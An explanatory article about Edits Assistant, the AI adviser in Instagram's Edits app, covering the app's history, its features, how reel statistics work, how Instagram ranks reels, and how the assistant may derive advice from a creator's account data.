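# Edits Assistant, the AI adviser in Instagram's Edits app

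## What is Edits, and who is it for?

Edits Assistant is an AI adviser for people who make videos for Instagram. Tate (2026) reported in *Meta introduces a new AI assistant for its Instagram creators* that users can ask it about their past or upcoming videos, and that its guidance draws on their own audience and best-performing posts. Instagram launched it on September 30, 2026 inside Edits, a separate app for planning, filming and editing videos and checking how they performed. Edits was about seventeen months old by then.

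Instagram is a social network for photos and short videos. It launched in October 2010 and belongs to Meta, the American company that also runs Facebook. Short vertical videos on Instagram are called reels, and people usually swipe through them one after another. Software picks which reels each person sees and in what order, so a reel can reach people who have never heard of its maker.

That possibility matters a lot to creators, the people who regularly publish videos or posts for an audience, often for income. Part of that income comes from brands that pay for a mention or a demonstration and want to know how many people will see it. Creators therefore care about reach, the number of different accounts that saw a post. A creator whose reels reach only existing followers also has few chances to gain new ones. In June 2026, Instagram gave Edits users a way to export data on their followers'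 active hours as a PDF for brands and partners, according to *Meta adds expanded analytics and AI restyle options to Edits* (Hutchinson, 2026).

### The CapCut gap

Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, announced Edits on Sunday, January 19, 2025. TikTok, the short-video app of the Chinese company ByteDance, had just gone offline in the United States under a law aimed at ByteDance. So had CapCut, ByteDance's video editor, which many people used to make TikTok videos and Instagram reels. MacRumors' *Instagram Unveils 'Edits' App as CapCut Rival* (2025) noted that Apple and Google had both removed CapCut from their app stores. ByteDance had launched CapCut in 2019, and Neowin's *Meta launches CapCut clone called Edits, plans feature updates soon* put its downloads from Google's store alone at more than a billion.

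The timing drew mockery. 9to5Mac's *Instagram announces new ‘Edits’ app amidst TikTok and CapCut ban* placed the announcement only hours after the shutdown and called it typical of a company that holds back new features until events force it to act. TikTok had already said, about twelve hours after going offline, that it was coming back, but CapCut was still missing, as Engadget's *Instagram is rushing out a new video editing app* reported. Mosseri replied that the app had been in development for months. Meta's later account supports this, dating the first tests with creators to 2024. But Mosseri also warned that the first version would be incomplete, and gave February as the release month while Apple's store listed March 13. Most likely, the project was real and the announcement was hurried. Hutchinson (2026), in *Edits launches for MacOS*, similarly wrote that Instagram built Edits mainly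 to compete with CapCut and saw an opportunity in the doubts about ByteDance's future in the US.

Edits came out on April 22, 2025, for iPhone and Android. In *One Year of Edits* (Westervelt, 2026), Brett Westervelt, who leads the Edits team, recalls that the team reviewed the app every Friday and often decided it wasn't good enough. By the time Edits launched, the gap CapCut had left in the market had probably closed. MacRumors' *Instagram Launches 'Edits' App to Replace CapCut* reported on launch day that CapCut had not returned to Apple's store, but readers soon replied in the comments that they could see it there.

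Mosseri addressed the announcement to people "passionate about making videos on your phone", according to PetaPixel's *Instagram Launches Video App ‘Edits,’ a Near-Clone of TikTok’s CapCut* (2025). When pressed on the app's resemblance to CapCut, he called Edits "CapCut, but more for creators than casual video makers." He expected a wider range of tools and "probably a smaller addressable audience". Engadget also reported the promise "Think new insights on why your videos are succeeding or struggling," so advice on performance was part of the pitch from the first day, twenty months before the assistant appeared.

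Soon after the release, Tubefilter, a trade publication on online video, reported that Edits had caught on beyond professionals. The app was at the top of the photo and video chart in Apple's store and had over a million downloads from Google's. By November 2026 it had more than 50 million users, according to *Instagram's Edits is now on desktop as a Mac app* (Bell, 2026). That figure can't be compared directly with CapCut's billion downloads, because it counts users, but Mosseri's guess that Edits would have a smaller audience seems right.

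### From idea to published reel

Suppose a home baker with 2,000 followers wants to make a 30-second reel about shaping a loaf. The baker downloads Edits for free and signs in with an Instagram account.

The baker can start in the Ideas tab, which shows the reels and audio they saved on Instagram alongside sticky notes. Lindsey Gamble's *Instagram’s Highly Anticipated Video Editing App, Edits, Has Arrived* adds that users can attach notes to the saved reels, which helps them remember what was good about each one. For firmer plans, the baker can use the storyboard, added in December 2025, which holds the script, clips and notes for the edit.

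The Inspiration feed shows reels with trending audio, which means songs and sound clips that many reels are currently using. At launch, Instagram's *Introducing Edits* (2025) presented it as a way for creators to "optimize" their content. A year later, Westervelt described a feed tailored to what each creator posts, so the baker presumably sees many reels about bread. Edits also has templates. Tapping one opens the project file behind a finished video, where the baker can see how its maker timed the cuts and then replace the clips.

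Creators then film with the app's camera, which records clips of up to ten minutes. It has settings for resolution and frame rate, a green screen for replacing the background, and a teleprompter that scrolls the script across the screen while the phone records. Westervelt wrote that the team built the teleprompter after creators complained about reading from their notes while filming.

The baker puts the clips on a timeline, a strip that shows them in playing order, and can cut and trim them to the exact frame. One button generates captions. Others add a recorded voiceover, sound effects, stickers or a second picture laid over the first. A cutout tool lifts an object out of its background, though Make Tech Easier's *How to Create Instagram Clips with Its New Edits App* found it "pretty buggy" in a hands-on test. Meta promised keyframes at launch and added them later. With these, the baker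 sets the picture's size and position at two moments and the software fills in the movement between them, which gives a slow zoom onto the dough. In Instagram's *Discover Edits tools built with creators to help you stand out*, a creator who makes videos with visual illusions calls the tool's adjustable speed curve "a game changer" for them.

The baker then exports the finished video in up to 4K resolution, without a watermark. Leaving out the watermark was a pointed choice in 2025, because CapCut's free version had long added a removable logo to the end of videos and, shortly before the shutdown, had started putting one in the corner as well. The baker can post the video straight to Instagram or Facebook, or use it anywhere else, including TikTok.

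Edits also includes insights, Instagram's name for the statistics it shows creators about their posts and audience. Meta's *Introducing Edits* (2025) promised real-time feedback on things that can affect how widely a video spreads, such as skip rate, roughly the share of viewers who swipe away almost at once. The current App Store listing for Instagram's *Edits* advertises a live dashboard for reels. Over its first year the app also gained summaries of a creator's comments and a weekly batch of generated ideas. In June 2026 Instagram added a chart of when followers are most active and a view that shows up to three reels side by side. The app therefore had much of what an adviser would need before the adviser was added, but creators couldn't yet ask questions about it.

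### What a reel's figures mean

Six statistics come up again and again in discussions of how a video did. The right-hand column gives invented figures for the baker's reel.

| Statistic | Meaning | The loaf reel |
|---|---|---|
| Views | Every play, including repeat plays by the same account | 12,000 |
| Reach | The number of different accounts that saw the reel | 9,000 |
| Retention | The share of viewers still watching at a given moment | 60% at 3 seconds, 25% at the end |
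| Saves | How many times viewers bookmarked the reel to find it again | 180 |
| Shares | How many times viewers passed the reel on to others | 90 |
| Follows | How many accounts began following the creator from the reel | 27 |

Views exceed reach because some people watched more than once, here 1.33 times on average. The baker has 2,000 followers, so at least 7,000 of the accounts reached belonged to strangers. At most about 0.4% of those strangers became followers, which is a low rate, but the baker had done nothing to find them.

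Retention is a curve with a value for each moment of the video, and its shape is more informative than any single point. The loaf reel lost 40% of its viewers in the first three seconds. Creators call these opening seconds the hook because they are meant to stop people from scrolling on, and creators usually re-cut them after a steep early drop. A sudden drop at second 18 would suggest a different problem, perhaps a dull stretch of kneading.

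Saves, shares and follows are forms of engagement, which means any measurable reaction to a post, including watching, liking and commenting. Raw totals can mislead. Suppose the baker had earlier posted a reel about sourdough starter that reached 3,000 accounts and collected 120 saves. The loaf reel reached three times as many accounts and got more saves, 180 against 120, but only 2% of the accounts it reached saved it, against 4% for the starter reel. Which video was better depends on what the baker wanted from it, and the table and retention curve don't show that.

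### The AI tools that came before the assistant

By September 2026 Meta had added a fair amount of AI to its video tools, though press coverage did not always distinguish Edits from Instagram. Some of the AI features were minor. Edits could animate still pictures when it launched, and in December 2025 it gained effects that stick to one person or object in a shot, such as a glittering outline. Those effects use SAM 3, a Meta model that picks out objects in images and video. Three other tools were more substantial.

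The most ambitious AI tool in Edits generates clips from scratch. A user taps the plus icon, chooses the AI option and describes the clip in words, optionally adding photos or videos. Our baker could use it to generate a shot of a ripe wheat field. The tool belongs to the editing app, since Instagram tells users on its help page, as quoted by Social Media Today, that they can generate a clip "by using AI on Edits". TechBriefly's *instagram launches ai video generation from text via edits* (late April 2026) misleadingly presented Edits as a feature within Instagram.

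Social Media Today also doubted that many people want such clips in their feeds, and worried about a flood of "AI slop", the common term for careless machine-made content. In the one figure it has published, Meta reported that the amount of video people generated in its separate Meta AI app tripled in the last quarter of 2025 compared with a year before. This does little to answer the doubt, because it measures how much video people make, not whether anyone enjoys watching it. Meta had also only just added Vibes, a feed of AI-made clips, to that app, so some of the increase may have come from people trying the new feature once.

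AI restyling changes the look of existing material, for instance by turning a street in July into a snowy one. According to Westervelt, a snow effect of this kind in Edits went viral after creators posted tutorials for it. The June 2026 update added more restyle options to the app. Instagram also offers restyling in Stories, its format for posts that disappear after a day. In November 2026, after the assistant's launch, Instagram released Effect Builder, a web tool that makes new effects from a written description. Hutchinson (2026) explained in *Instagram launches visual effects creator for Edits* that the tool is part of Edits, but the effects people publish with it go to Stories.

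First Draft, the newest of the three, arrived on August 25, 2026. The user selects several clips and taps once, and the software cuts out the pauses, trims each clip to the part it selects as best and joins the pieces into a rough reel. The user can then reorder or undo anything. First Draft appears to be a feature of Instagram itself rather than Edits. Hutchinson (2026), in *Instagram launches First Draft for Reels*, described it as an addition to the way people make reels on Instagram and mentioned Edits separately, as another set of tools to use with it.

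A baker with all three could fill a gap in the footage, put snow on the windowsill and have a rough cut within minutes. As Meta and Instagram have described them, though, these tools work only on the material and instructions that the user supplies for that video, so they don't take into account that the starter reel earned twice the rate of saves.

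## What did Instagram launch on September 30, 2026?

On September 30, Instagram added a chat to Edits where creators can ask about their own accounts. The baker can ask why the starter reel earned twice the rate of saves, and what to film next. Brett Westervelt announced the feature on Instagram's blog for creators in a post titled "Meet the Edits assistant, the one that knows your Instagram", as the Taiwanese journalist 林 reported in *Instagram Edits新增AI助理，影片成效怎麼問才有用？* (2026).

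Meta calls the assistant a "creative partner that knows you and your audience", according to *Meta adds AI assistant to Edits* (Hutchinson, 2026). Meta says it combines data on the account's follows, views, retention, likes and shares with the comments on the creator's posts, current trends on Instagram and the interests of the creator's audience.

### From the first tests to the release

Begeek's *L’IA d’Instagram vous explique pourquoi vos vidéos marchent* (2026) gives Westervelt's account of how the Edits team developed the assistant with a group of creators. The creators most often wanted a tool that would do the analysis and leave the editing decisions to them. This is the company's own summary of what its testers wanted, and it closely matches the product.

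At the start of June, Meta launched a similar assistant for Facebook creators. On June 10, it previewed the Edits version at an invitation-only event for creators in Los Angeles. The Next Web's *Meta adds an AI assistant and desktop version to its CapCut rival* (2026) reported that attendees were already testing it. At that stage, the assistant used data such as views and retention to identify what was going well, suggested topics for new videos and pointed out trending audio. Hutchinson (2026), in *Edits is getting a desktop version and an AI production assistant*, expected it to work much like a chatbot Meta had recently added to its creator dashboard.

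Everyone else got smaller additions that day. Edits gained a Beta tab for trying unfinished features, a breakdown of the audience by demographic group and a topic search in the Inspiration feed. Creators could also make several versions of one video to test against each other, which is useful with an adviser because they can try a suggested hook beside the old one.

Meta also said at the event that videos made with Edits had a 10% higher save rate and a 2% higher reshare rate than other videos, and that more than half of the people who watch reels on Instagram saw something made with Edits every day. The 10% is presumably relative, which for the loaf reel would mean 198 saves instead of 180. But the comparison doesn't show that Edits caused the difference, since people who download a separate editing app probably put more work into their videos anyway. It also isn't evidence that the assistant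 helps, because hardly anyone had it at the time.

By September, Meta's description of the assistant had grown to include follows, likes, shares and comments among its data, and hooks, captions and scripts among its uses. Some of these may be new since June, and others may already have been available to testers.

### Who could use it on the first day?

Reports of the launch differ on whether people could use the assistant yet. Adam Mosseri wrote that it was live for all creators in the United States, in a message that OnlineMarketing.de reproduced in *Instagram Creator bekommen Edits AI Assistant* (2026). Hutchinson wrote the same day that Edits users would "soon be able to access" it. A day later, Diaz wrote in *Meta launches 'Edits Assistant' for Instagram* (2026) that Meta was rolling it out.

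Mosseri's message should settle whether the assistant had launched in the United States, because he runs Instagram and was describing a finished release, while "soon" was a reporter's wording. His message also fits Westervelt's announcement, which, according to 林, named the United States as the first country to get the assistant. New features can take a while to reach every phone, so some American creators may not have had it yet that afternoon. For creators in other countries, nobody could give a more definite date than "soon".

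Instagram gave no date for releasing the assistant in Taiwan, and 林 noted that the company had not announced whether it would work in Traditional Chinese. Edits was already available there in Traditional Chinese, with live statistics for reels, so Taiwanese creators had the figures but had to interpret them on their own.

### What a creator can ask

Suppose the baker lives in Ohio and has the feature. The baker opens Edits, taps the chat icon in the lower right of the screen and types a question. Instagram and reporters covering the launch described six main uses. The baker's requests below are invented examples of them.

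The most obvious use is asking the assistant to explain a video's results. A baker might ask, "Why did my loaf reel reach more people than my starter reel but get a lower rate of saves?" The baker can work out the save rates without help, but the assistant is supposed to offer a reason, such as many viewers leaving the loaf reel before the useful part. Whether it can identify the real reason is harder to say and depends on how it gets from account data to advice.

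A second use is finding patterns over time, with questions such as "Which kinds of video have kept people watching longest since the summer?" Meta claims that the assistant can bring out insights that are "hard to see from the metrics alone", which is plausible for a question like this. The comparison view that Edits gained in June holds at most three reels, and a baker who posts twice a week has about 26 after three months. Sorting them by subject and comparing the groups is tedious, and many people would never do it.

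The baker can also ask for ideas: "Suggest three reels for people who saved the starter reel. I have a cheap oven and one free evening." Edits already generated a batch of ideas each week, so the main gain is that the baker can add conditions, turn down a suggestion and ask for another in conversation.

According to 林, Mia Sato of The Verge reported that the assistant suggests hooks, captions, scripts and popular music. Captions here are the text that accompanies a post, not the subtitles that Edits generates from speech. For a smaller job like hooks and captions, the baker might write: "The loaf reel opens with me weighing flour. Give me two openings that show the finished bread first, and a caption that names the flour."

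For audio, the baker might ask, "Which trending songs would suit a slow video of kneading?" The Inspiration feed already shows reels with trending audio, but the baker has to scroll through it to find something that fits.

Writing a script is the most demanding task for the assistant. A baker could ask it to "Write a 30-second script about why dough sticks to the hands, in short sentences that I can read aloud," then read the result from the app's teleprompter. 林 advises creators to check such scripts line by line, including any claims about people, products and prices. The baker should also check any oven temperatures.

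林 also offers sample requests that are more demanding than the ones above. In one, a cook asks the assistant to compare retention across the past 30 days' cooking tutorials, list the videos, period and data behind its answer, and note anything for which the data is insufficient. Another request is for two openings for the next video, each with the older video it draws on and the difference it would test.

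This is good advice because if the baker only asks "How did my reels do?", the assistant has to choose a measure, and the answer can depend on that choice. A list of the videos it used also helps the baker check the answer.

### The cook with the greenhouse

Instagram's announcement named one creator who had used the assistant. The owner of @turnipvegan, an account mainly about food, had also been filming the construction of a greenhouse in the desert. 林 reports that the creator learned through the assistant that the greenhouse videos were doing better than the cooking ones.

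The example is believable, and the finding would be useful to a creator. Someone who thinks of an account as a cooking account may well treat the other videos as a sideline and never compare the two groups. But Instagram chose the example, and it didn't say how large the difference was or what period it covered. "Better" could mean more views, more follows or longer watching, and a creator might make different decisions depending on which it was.

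The finding also leaves the creator to work out what attracted viewers and what to film next. Viewers may have liked the greenhouse itself, or they may have liked following a long project with an uncertain end. 林 suggests that creators look at whether the subject, the personal story or the presentation drew people in, and then try one of them in the next video. If the long project was the attraction, the creator could stay with food and film a month of attempts at one difficult dish, but that series would probably disappoint viewers who came for the greenhouse.

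Independent tests would be better evidence than an example from the company, but the release in a single country made them harder to do. 林 was writing for readers in Taiwan and Begeek for readers in France, where creators had no access yet, and both relied on Instagram's announcement.

### The daily limit

The assistant is free up to a daily limit on prompts, which Instagram did not specify at launch. Meta One, Meta's paid subscription, is meant to raise that limit. Begeek presented this as a bonus for subscribers, but 林 noted that the option to buy more usage was still to come. In the first days, a creator who reached the limit apparently had to wait until the next day.

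How much the prompt limit matters depends on its size, which is unknown. The baker's six requests above would use six prompts, and follow-up questions would presumably count too. Fifty prompts a day would be plenty for someone who posts twice a week. With five, the baker would have to ration them, and it would help to specify the videos, the period and the measure in a single request.

### What it leaves to the creator

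The uses Instagram announced at launch for Edits Assistant all produce answers, suggestions or text, and the assistant does not edit videos. For example, it can tell a baker that viewers leave during the kneading and suggest a shorter version, but the baker has to make the cut in the timeline. Creators also still film the clips, put them in order and post the reel themselves.

Unlike Edits Assistant, First Draft works on the clips and ignores how earlier reels performed. A creator could use both for the same reel, but Instagram did not present them as one tool, and the creator has to transfer the advice from one to the other.

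In the week before Instagram's launch, YouTube announced a conversational video-editing tool planned for early 2027. Begeek expected it to help more directly with the cutting than Edits Assistant.

According to Westervelt, the assistant does the research and the creator makes the creative choices. That is true of the editing but less true of the writing, because the assistant will write a hook or a script on request, and these are a large part of what makes a reel someone's own. The creator can reject the draft, but one who reads out a generated script has handed over more than the research. Hutchinson objected on the day of the launch that creators could lose their originality this way.

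### Edits on the Mac

The largest change to Edits that autumn came on November 5, when Instagram released the desktop version it had promised in June. It runs on Macs and has more precise color tools and a timeline with several tracks for video and sound. Creators can publish from it straight to Instagram, including as trial reels, which Instagram first shows to people who don't follow the creator.

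In June, Meta said creators would be able to move projects smoothly between phone and computer. But Bergmann (2026), in *Instagram Edits schafft den Sprung auf den Mac*, reported that users could not yet continue an iPhone project on the Mac. Instagram said it was working on this and planned weekly updates. For now, the baker can't start a reel on the phone after a chat with the assistant and then finish it on the Mac.

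It is also unclear whether the assistant works on the Mac. In the remarks Hutchinson quoted, Westervelt praised the music library, effects, automatic subtitles and color tools, but did not mention the assistant. Creators probably still have to ask it their questions on a phone.

The Mac version does support another kind of AI. Users can switch on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting AI systems to other software. The option is meant for people who work with AI agents, programs that carry out many-step tasks on their own. An agent can assemble a video in Edits, and the user can then continue editing it by hand, according to Levytam (2026), in *Instagram Launches Free Edits App for Mac With 4K Exports*.

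A creator can therefore have an AI put a video together in Edits, as long as the creator supplies the agent. Westervelt did not say in the same remarks whether such an agent can read the creator's insights. If it can't, the creator has to tell the agent what the assistant found. The baker would learn on the phone that viewers leave during the kneading, and would then have to tell the agent on the Mac to shorten that part.

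## What decides how many people a reel reaches?

Shortening the kneading footage will bring the loaf reel more viewers only if Instagram's ranking system, the software that picks and orders posts, responds to the change. The system picks posts separately for each user, so a reel's reach is the total of many individual selections.

Meta publishes "system cards", pages that explain how the AI behind one part of an app picks posts. One of them, *Instagram Reels Chaining AI system*, updated in November 2025, covers the reels that people swipe through. The software gathers reels that a user might like, removes any that Instagram doesn't recommend and cuts the rest down to about 100. It then predicts how the user would react to each one, turns the predictions into a score and sorts the reels by that score.

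### Which reels can Instagram recommend?

Instagram allows some posts that it won't recommend to strangers. *Instagram Ranking Explained* (Mosseri, 2023) gives the examples of videos of people fighting and posts that show the use of tobacco, vaping products or medicines. If an account breaks the rules repeatedly, Instagram stops recommending any of its posts for a while.

The baker is more likely to run into the rules on quality and originality. As of May 2023, Instagram made reels less visible if they had a watermark, borders, low resolution or no sound, if they were mostly text, or if they focused on political issues. It did the same to reels that someone had already posted on Instagram. As worded, that rule covers both copies of other people's reels and a creator's own reel uploaded a second time. It doesn't cover a new video about an old idea, so the baker can safely film a reel about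 shaping a loaf even if many already exist. Instagram may have changed the details of these rules since 2023.

The watermark rule matters to creators who post the same video on several apps, because a copy saved from another app may carry that app's logo. Edits exports videos without a watermark.

When reach drops for no obvious reason, creators often suspect "shadowbanning", where Instagram quietly hides their posts. Mosseri denied that Instagram intended to hide them or that it holds posts back to sell ads, arguing that Meta does better business when the whole app is more engaging. Creators can't check that claim, but the app's Account Status page shows whether Instagram can recommend their posts and lets them appeal if it can't. A baker whose reach suddenly collapses can check there before rewriting any hooks.

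### How a reel gets its score

Instagram can't examine every reel closely for every user, so it begins with fast, rough methods and saves the slow, accurate ones for a short list. Meta has described this in most detail for Explore, the page where people discover posts from accounts they don't follow. According to Meta's *Instagram Explore AI system*, updated in June 2026, the software first fetches up to 1,500 posts for a user. A fast model narrows these to 100, which a larger model then ranks.

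The first selection relies heavily on similarity. Meta's *Scaling Instagram Explore recommendations system* (2023) explains that one neural network turns each user into a list of numbers, and a second does the same for each post. Training brings users' numbers close to those of the posts they engage with, so the software can find candidates by looking for posts with numbers near the user's. It also looks for posts that resemble ones the user has liked, saved or shared. Someone who saves bread recipes will probably have a few bread reels among their candidates. The software may never consider the loaf reel for someone who only watches football, however good the reel is.

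For reels, the software then estimates how likely the user is to leave within three seconds, comment, share the reel or follow its maker, among other things. It also estimates whether the user will watch more of the reel than 95% of people do for reels of the same length. Comparing reels of equal length presumably keeps a six-second clip from ranking higher just because it is easy to finish.

Meta's 2023 article then gives a formula for combining the predictions. In general form, it is:

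Score = (weight 1 × probability of reaction 1) + (weight 2 × probability of reaction 2) + … − (weight × probability of an unwanted reaction)

A weight sets how much a reaction counts. Meta gave no values for the weights, and its formula is for Explore, not reels. Instagram probably scores reels in a similar way, since Mosseri described the two processes as very similar.

All the numbers in this example, including the weights, are invented. Instagram has to fill one free place in a user's feed with either the baker's loaf reel or a reel about a dog.

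| Predicted reaction | Weight | Loaf reel | Dog reel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watches to the end | 2 | 30% | 45% |
| Likes it | 3 | 5% | 10% |
| Sends it to a friend | 10 | 3% | 1% |
| Leaves within three seconds | −1 | 40% | 30% |
| **Score** | | **0.65** | **1.00** |

The loaf reel's score is 0.60 + 0.15 + 0.30 − 0.40 = 0.65, so the dog reel ranks first. If Instagram tripled the weight on sends to 30, the loaf reel would rank first, by 1.25 to 1.20. The result also depends on the user. For someone who keeps a sourdough starter, the predictions for the loaf reel might be 60%, 12%, 5% and 15%. With the original weights, its score would then be 1.91, well ahead of the dog reel.

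The software can still adjust the order after scoring. On Explore, for example, it may separate posts by the same author, so a strong second reel from the baker might appear lower down.

### Watch time, likes and sends

In January 2025, Mosseri said the three signals that matter most for ranking are watch time, likes and sends, which are shares by direct message. Social Media Today quoted him advising creators to track average watch time, likes per reach and sends per reach in their insights. His 2023 list for reels was similar. It had resharing, watching to the end, liking and visiting the reel's audio page. Instagram treats that visit as a hint that the viewer may want to make a reel too.

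Neither list includes saves, which may help explain the baker's results. The starter reel had twice the loaf reel's save rate but reached a third as many accounts. Suppose viewers shared the starter reel 15 times, equal to 0.5% of the accounts it reached. The loaf reel's 90 shares equal 1%, twice that rate. This would fit the loaf reel's wider reach but wouldn't prove the cause. Saves still matter for Explore, because Mosseri listed them among its most important predictions.

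Likes matter more for reaching followers, and sends matter more for reaching everyone else, according to Torro's *Instagram Algorithm 2025 (Explained by Adam Mosseri)*, a summary of Mosseri's videos. One plausible reason is that people like a friend's post partly out of politeness, but send a stranger's video only if they think someone will enjoy it. A baker who wants new followers should therefore focus more on sends, and can use a trial reel to measure them among strangers.

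Followers don't automatically see everything an account posts either. For the main feed, Meta's *Instagram Feed AI system* describes a separate process that picks about 700 posts from the accounts a person follows and scores about 500 of them. Among other things, it predicts how long the person will spend on a post and whether they will skip it or send it to someone. One input to the prediction about sending is whether the post is informative, such as a tutorial or how-to. For suggested posts in the same feed, Meta's *Instagram Feed Recommendations AI system* lists a rating of how informative a post is, produced entirely by a language model. Meta doesn't give the weight of that rating, but it probably helps someone who teaches people to shape bread.

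The first viewers have a lot of influence. Mosseri said on a podcast that Instagram shows a new post to a fairly small group and then evaluates early signals such as watch time, saves and shares, as Pitch's *How Instagram ranks posts* reported. According to the system card for reels, inputs to the predictions include how many people watched at least three seconds of the reel and how many followers it has brought its maker, so early viewers' reactions change the predictions for later ones.

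This means luck can affect how many people a reel reaches. If 1% of viewers would send the loaf reel to a friend and Instagram first shows it to 200 people, the baker can expect two sends on average. But there is about a 13% chance of none, assuming the viewers act independently.

### What changed in 2026

Instagram now depends less on those early reactions because its software can analyze the content of a new reel. In Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), finance chief Susan Li said a language model now processes every public reel and feed post on Instagram and records features such as topic and tone. Li added that Meta's largest ranking models can identify high-quality new reels when people create them. In principle, the software can match the loaf reel with keen bakers before anyone has watched it.

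New posts also make up more of what Instagram recommends. By the second quarter, over half of the recommended posts in the main feed were less than a day old, more than double the share a year earlier. In the third quarter, nearly 45% of recommended reels were that new, up more than 11 percentage points in three months, according to 东方财富网's *Muse点燃AI增长新叙事！Meta财报会* (2026), an abridged Chinese translation of Meta's October call. This helps a reel on its first day but leaves a smaller share of recommendations for older reels, so a tutorial that would once have gathered viewers for weeks may now stop gaining them sooner.

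On the October call, Meta also described a new model that scores a sequence of reels together rather than one at a time, so the dog example is simpler than the current system. A reel's chances may now depend on the reels around it, so a third bread video in a row might do worse than the first.

Meta reported that total time spent on Instagram grew by a double-digit percentage in the second quarter compared with a year before, which Li credited mainly to better recommendations. It reported record time per user in the third quarter, again with double-digit growth. Meta said its largest single ranking release for reels raised the number of visits to the app by 0.15%, and later changes to relevance raised the time people spent watching reels by more than 4%.

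These are Meta's own figures for investors, and they measure how much people use the app. More watching gives creators more views to compete for, but it doesn't necessarily give any one creator a larger audience. It also doesn't show whether people value what they watch, although Instagram surveys users about whether reels were worth their time.

Smaller changes happen all the time. Meta's *Journey to 1000 models* (2025) reported that Instagram's recommendations used over 1,000 models, with more than ten launches a week. Some of these models rank comments or notifications, but engineers also constantly run experiments, some of which change the weights. By October 2026, Meta was testing whether Muse Wonder, its most capable language model, could improve the recommendation system by itself. If the baker posted the starter reel in June and the loaf reel in September, somewhat different systems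 ranked them.

### How viewers adjust their own feeds

Viewers can overrule some of these predictions. If someone taps "Not interested" on a suggested post in the main feed, Instagram stops suggesting that author's posts to them there and tries to show fewer similar ones. People can also hide suggested posts whose captions contain certain words, limit sensitive content, or pause suggestions in the main feed for 30 days. The "Following" view leaves out recommendations and shows posts from followed accounts, newest first.

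A newer control, a page called "Your Algo", lets people tune their recommendations by typing requests in ordinary language. *Instagram is testing a more convenient way to tune recommendations* (Mangalam, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Instagram was testing shortcuts to this tool for people browsing the main feed and reels. A request for "more bread baking" could bring the loaf reel to someone whose past behavior showed no interest in baking. A request for less food would make that person less likely to see it.

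### What the baker can change

The baker has most control over whether Instagram can recommend the reel. Checking Account Status, uploading an original video and leaving out watermarks take a few minutes. The baker also chooses the subject, the length, the hook and what the video offers, all of which affect how people react. In the invented example, a better hook might cut the share of people who leave early from 40% to 20% and raise the share who finish to 40%. The loaf reel's score would then rise from 0.65 to 1.05, just above the dog reel's score.

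But the dog's owner can improve their opening too. The baker can't control which other reels compete for the same place, what the viewer has watched before or how Instagram sets the weights that week. A creator can make a reel more likely to do well with the people who see it, but can't choose how many people see it.

Meta has not said that Edits Assistant can see ranking scores, and they are not in the data it has listed for the assistant. Even if the assistant could see them, it would have no single score to report, because the loaf reel gets a different one for each user. It could use the listed data to tell the baker that 40% of viewers left within three seconds, but not how often Instagram showed users a dog reel instead.

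## How does the assistant get from account data to advice, and can it say why a video did well?

Meta has named eight inputs for the assistant: follows, views, retention, likes, shares, comments, trends on Instagram and the interests of the creator's audience. Saves aren't on the list, although the baker's first question was about them. In the passage Hutchinson quoted, Meta introduced the account statistics with "things like", so they are probably only examples. Instagram already shows creators their saves, so it would be odd to keep that figure from the assistant. Meta hasn't explained how it works out an audience's interests. Most likely it looks at what those people watch, like and share elsewhere on Instagram, since the ranking system needs the same information.

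Edits Assistant may well share much of its design with the assistant that Meta launched for Facebook creators in June. That tool draws on a page's audience, engagement trends and best-performing content, according to Meta's *meet creator assistant* (2026). In *Introducing Creator Assistant, Plus More Languages For AI Translations on Facebook*, Meta adds the creator's style to the list and promises that the tool will learn a creator's goals over time. It's unclear whether Edits Assistant remembers goals, so it makes sense for a baker who wants followers more than views to say so in the question.

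### Which model does it use, and does it watch the videos?

Meta hasn't said which language model runs Edits Assistant. An obvious candidate is Muse Spark, which Meta released in April 2026 and promised to bring to Instagram within weeks (*Introducing Muse Spark*, 2026). DeepLearning.AI's *Life After Llama* reports that the model accepts text, images and speech and can use tools, meaning other software that it calls on for data or calculations. Those abilities would suit the job. But Meta could have chosen a smaller model to keep down the cost of a free chat, and it can replace the model at any time.

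Meta also hasn't said whether the assistant analyzes the videos themselves, and the video file isn't among the eight inputs. The greenhouse example doesn't settle the question, because the assistant could have used captions to tell the greenhouse videos from the cooking ones before finding that the greenhouse videos did better.

The assistant could also work from written descriptions made earlier by another model. In *Describe What You See with Multimodal Large Language Models*, De Nadai, Damianou and Lalmas (2025) used AI models to turn the pictures and sound of short videos into text, which they gave to recommendation systems. They found the approach promising. Instagram already does something similar, using a language model to record the topic and tone of every public reel. With access to those records, the assistant could identify a reel as cheerful and about bread without opening the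 file.

That still wouldn't be enough to answer some of the baker's questions. A retention curve shows that viewers left at second 18. To say that they left during the kneading, the assistant also needs information about what was on screen then, which a label for the whole reel doesn't contain. The baker can test whether it has this information by asking what happens at a given moment in an old reel, preferably one that neither the caption nor the spoken words describe.

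### From a question to an answer

Assistants that answer questions about data usually pair a language model with ordinary software that looks up the figures. Meta may have built Edits Assistant this way, though this is inferred from similar systems. If so, a question such as "Which kinds of video have kept people watching longest since the summer?" would go through about five steps.

1. The model interprets the question. "Longest" could mean the most seconds or the largest share of the video. Suppose people watch a 60-second reel for 18 seconds on average and a 15-second reel for 9. The first wins on seconds, but the second wins on share, by 60% to 30%.
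2. The model writes a request for data, perhaps for the length and average watch time of every reel since September 1, and the software sends back a table. If the baker meant June, or if the software returns only the latest 20 reels, the answer will cover fewer videos than the baker thinks.
3. The model sorts the reels into kinds. Cinnamon buns could go under bread or under cakes, and with only a few reels in each group, moving one can change the result.
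4. The model, or a small program that it writes, compares the groups. A program is safer for this, because language models sometimes slip when they do sums in running text.
5. The model writes the answer, and here it may add a reason that nothing in the table supports. "Viewers stay for your calm voice" is pleasant to read and might be true, but average watch times can't show it.

A large account could have more comments than the model can process at once. Muse Spark's limit is 262,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), or some 13,000 comments at about 20 tokens each. The baker won't get near that limit, but a creator with a million followers could pass it in a week. The software would then have to select some comments or summarize them first. If it favors the most-liked comments, the advice will reflect those more than the rest.

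Creators can catch many of these errors by asking which videos and period an answer is based on, as 林 advises. They can then check the views, dates and watch times against the app's insights. Meta warns users of a different product, its AI chats with businesses, that answers may be inaccurate. On the same help page, it describes all guidance from its AI as suggestions that "do not guarantee any particular outcome". The same is probably true of guidance in Edits.

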